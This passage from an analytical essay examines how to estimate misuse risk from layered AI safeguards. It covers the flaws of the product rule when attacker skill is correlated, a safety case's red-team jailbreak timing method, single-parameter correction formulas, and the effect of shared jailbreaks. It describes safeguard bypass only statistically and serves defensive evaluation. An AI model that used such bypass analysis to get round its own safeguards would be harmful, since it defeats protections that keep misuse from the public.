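Differences in skill within a class can still cause errors. The models correctly use the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, but a specialist who pictures a typical member of the class may give the same answer whether or not the previous step is assumed to have succeeded. With the two kinds of expert above, that specialist would answer 60% for the second safeguard, when the correct answer is 75%.

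The models also leave out AI safeguards by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest adding a single factor for the chance that an attacker gets that access. This factor would fit a tiered calculation if each class of attacker had its own value. Using the same value for every class would repeat the mistake in the product rule, because the hackers who can do the most damage may also be the best at getting past the safeguards.

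*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, from May 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. It considers only "novices", which it defines as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice in this sense can still be very good at jailbreaking.

In the safety case's method, red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests while most of the safeguards run together. Each member's results are plotted as a curve of how many requests they fulfil as they spend more time. Testing the safeguards together captures any tendency for them to fail together, and plotting a separate curve for each member preserves differences in skill.

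The model then combines the time needed to evade the safeguards with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to spend. Jailbreaking delays attackers, and some give up before they finish. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success given the time attackers spend.

The equations have no term for a link between persistence and skill at evading safeguards. Suppose an attack takes eight weeks of work in addition to jailbreaking. Half of attackers are willing to spend 12 weeks in total, and the other half only four. Half need one week for jailbreaking, and the other half need six. Only attackers who will spend 12 weeks and need one week for jailbreaking can finish. If persistence and skill are unrelated, 25% of attackers can finish. If the persistent attackers are also the skilled ones, 50% can, and if the persistent attackers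 are the unskilled ones, none can.

A similar problem arises with account bans, which a separate red team evaluates. The developer uses that team's results to decide how many hours to add to the main team's times. Suppose bans delay attackers by 50 hours on average but delay the most skilled by only five, and the most skilled need ten hours to beat the other safeguards. Adding the average puts their total at 60 hours, when it should be 15. The average over all attackers would still be right, but the estimate would be too high for the most skilled, who are the most likely to succeed.

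The safety case relies on red-team members being more competent on average than the novices they represent to make its estimates cautious. A higher average isn't enough. Suppose every member of a team passes each safeguard 10% of the time, about twice the users' average of 4.9% in the running example. Only 1% of the team's attempts would pass both safeguards, compared with 1.84% of the users' attempts, because the users include experts who are more skilled than anyone on the team. An appendix sets the stricter aim of hiring contractors whose jailbreaking skill is an upper bound on the novices', which would be enough if it held for the most skilled novices as well as typical ones.

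Sharma and colleagues include a simple model of harm from a process with many steps, which they describe as illustrative. To be cautious, they give every attacker their best red-teamer's results, which they treat as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. They also assume the steps are independent and equally difficult. If ten steps all required detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if 60% of attackers could get every answer and the rest could get none, the chance for a randomly chosen attacker would be 60%. Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk, even when the assumption about skill is cautious.

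### Corrections with a single parameter

Some analysts keep the average rates and add one number to account for joint failure. A common choice in engineering is the beta factor, the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the components together. For two equally strong safeguards with average bypass rate m, it gives

joint bypass rate = beta × m + [(1 − beta) × m]².

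The running example fits this formula with a beta of about 0.35, although its safeguards have no common cause of failure in the usual sense.

Patil uses a different formula in CivicShield (March 2026), the seven-layer design for government chatbots:

joint bypass rate = (product of the average rates)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the worst layer)^ρ.

ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for fully correlated ones. For two equally strong layers, the formula reduces to m^(2 − ρ), so the effective number of layers is 2 − ρ. The running example has 1.33 effective layers, so its ρ is about 0.67.

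Patil applies the formula to four layers with assumed bypass rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, whose product is 0.045%. Patil reports combined bypass rates of 0.8% for a ρ of 0.3, 3.5% for 0.5 and 8.2% for 0.7, but the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3% if the worst layer is the one with the 30% rate. The 8.2% is also impossible, because one layer lets through only 5% of attacks, so no more than 5% can get past all four. The formula also exceeds that limit once ρ is above about 0.72, unless it uses the smallest bypass rate in place of the worst layer's.

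Even a sound formula has a parameter that depends on the attackers. The table below shows four such parameters, fitted to the half-expert red team, and the joint bypass rates they predict in two user populations. Each method is also given the correct average bypass rates for those users.

| Method | Joint rate with 5% experts | Joint rate with 1% experts |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.24% | 0.07% |
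| Red team's understatement factor | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| Red team's ρ in Patil's formula | 1.21% | 0.47% |
| Red team's phi | 2.07% | 1.05% |
| Red team's beta factor | 2.54% | 1.32% |
| Bypass rates for each tier | 1.84% | 0.40% |

The last row is the true rate. Every other method is wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 for at least one population, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. The safeguards are the same throughout, and only the mix of attackers changes. Each fitted number depends partly on the mix of attackers in the red team, so it doesn't hold for users with a different mix.

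The number of safeguards matters too. If we fit the parameters to two safeguards in the running example and use them to predict the joint rate for three, the beta factor gives 1.74% and Patil's formula gives 0.69%, while the true rate is 1.08%.

Inferring the parameter from the safeguards' design is also risky. Patil argues that the correlation between two layers' failures can't exceed the overlap in the information they use, plus a small allowance for attacks that work regardless of what information the layers use. For two layers with average bypass rates of 4.9% and no overlap, that allowance is less than 0.01, while phi in the running example is 0.34. Patil expects little overlap because CivicShield's layers draw on different fields, such as aviation safety and cryptography. But if experts' messages differ from novices' in ways that affect both layers, the layers share information about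 who is attacking, even if one examines wording and the other the course of the conversation.

A single parameter can still be useful if a developer measures it for the actual attackers and safeguards and updates it when they change. But a developer who can do that can usually measure the joint bypass rate directly.

### From bypass to harm

A harm estimate also needs the chance that a successful attacker can use the answer to cause harm. Suppose novices can do so 1% of the time and experts 30%. If the experts at bypassing safeguards are also the experts at using the answer, the chance of harm per attempt is

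5% × 60% × 60% × 30% + 95% × 2% × 2% × 1% = 0.54%.

If the two skills are unrelated and 5% of people are expert at each, the average chance of using an answer is 2.45%. Multiplying this by the joint bypass rate of 1.838% gives 0.045%, a twelfth as much.

The true relationship is probably between these. In the next table, the share of people who are expert at each task stays at 5%, while the number who are expert at both varies.

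| Bypass experts who are also experts in the subject | Harmful outcomes per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 5% (unrelated skills) | 45 |
| 20% | 123 |
| 50% | 280 |
| All | 540 |

This overlap has a larger effect than many details of the safeguards, but neither published model estimates it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues classify attackers by hacking ability but not by skill at bypassing safeguards. The safety case measures that skill but gives all its novices the same curve for their chance of success in the subject. Combining the two models would require a survey or test that measures both skills in the same people.

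The overlap between individuals may not be the right figure if people work together. A chemist who can't jailbreak a model might pay someone who can. The pair would have both skills, even if the skills are unrelated across individuals.

An estimate of the harm that AI adds should also subtract the harm attackers could cause without it, as the safety case does. Suppose subject experts could already cause the harm 25% of the time and novices never could. The AI's answer then adds five percentage points for experts and one for novices. If the same people have both skills, the added risk is 0.09 percentage points per attempt, compared with 0.022 if the skills are unrelated. The relationship between the skills now changes the result by a factor of four instead of twelve.

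### When the mix of attackers changes

Safeguards can change who attacks. Suppose identity checks and the threat of prosecution deter 80% of the novices in the running example but none of the experts. The number of people who get past both safeguards falls only from 1,838 to 1,808, but the number of attempts falls from 100,000 to 24,000, so the joint bypass rate rises from 1.8% to 7.5%. A developer who looked only at the rate would think the safeguards had become much worse. A risk estimate should therefore report the expected number of successes as well as the rate.

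Better tools can increase the number of attackers as well as their skill. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues' models, the number of attacks grows most for amateur phishing and for data theft by a low-skilled class of hacker. AI does not consistently help low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more in these models. Most of the estimates come from an AI model playing the role of a cybersecurity specialist, so they are weak evidence. If AI mainly attracts more novices, the joint bypass rate will fall while the number of successes rises slightly, but both can rise sharply if AI makes each novice better at bypassing safeguards.

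A shared jailbreak gives novices some of an expert's ability at once. If 10% of the novices obtain a method that passes both safeguards 36% of the time, the number of people who succeed rises from 1,838 to about 5,250. The effect on harm depends on who can use the answers. If only the bypass experts have subject expertise, harmful outcomes rise from 540 to about 575, because most of the people who newly succeed can do little with the answers. If bypass skill and subject expertise are unrelated, harmful outcomes rise from 45 to about 129, because the method reaches subject experts whom the safeguards had been stopping.

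The safety case simulates this kind of event by making the safeguards stop working for everyone at a chosen moment and tracking how fast the risk grows. In its example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold, longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attack, but news of a working jailbreak might attract more attackers, which would leave less time to respond.

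Competition results and records of banned accounts don't show the true share of experts, so a single estimate would seem more precise than it is. The table shows results for three plausible shares. In the last two columns, the share applies to both skills.

| Experts' share | Joint rate, all experts alike | Joint rate, half the experts at 90% and half at 30% | Chance of harm, skills unrelated | Chance of harm, same people |
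|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.49% | 0.005% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 1.84% | 2.29% | 0.045% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 3.64% | 4.54% | 0.14% | 1.08% |

The chance of harm varies by a factor of about 200 across the table, mostly because of who the attackers are and what else they can do.

When the range is this wide, it helps to find the expert share at which the decision would change. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the joint bypass rate is below 1%. With the bypass rates in the running example, the system meets that condition only if experts make fewer than 2.7% of attempts. The product rule would put the limit at 13.8%. Reviewers who can't agree on the exact share may still agree on whether it is below 2.7%.
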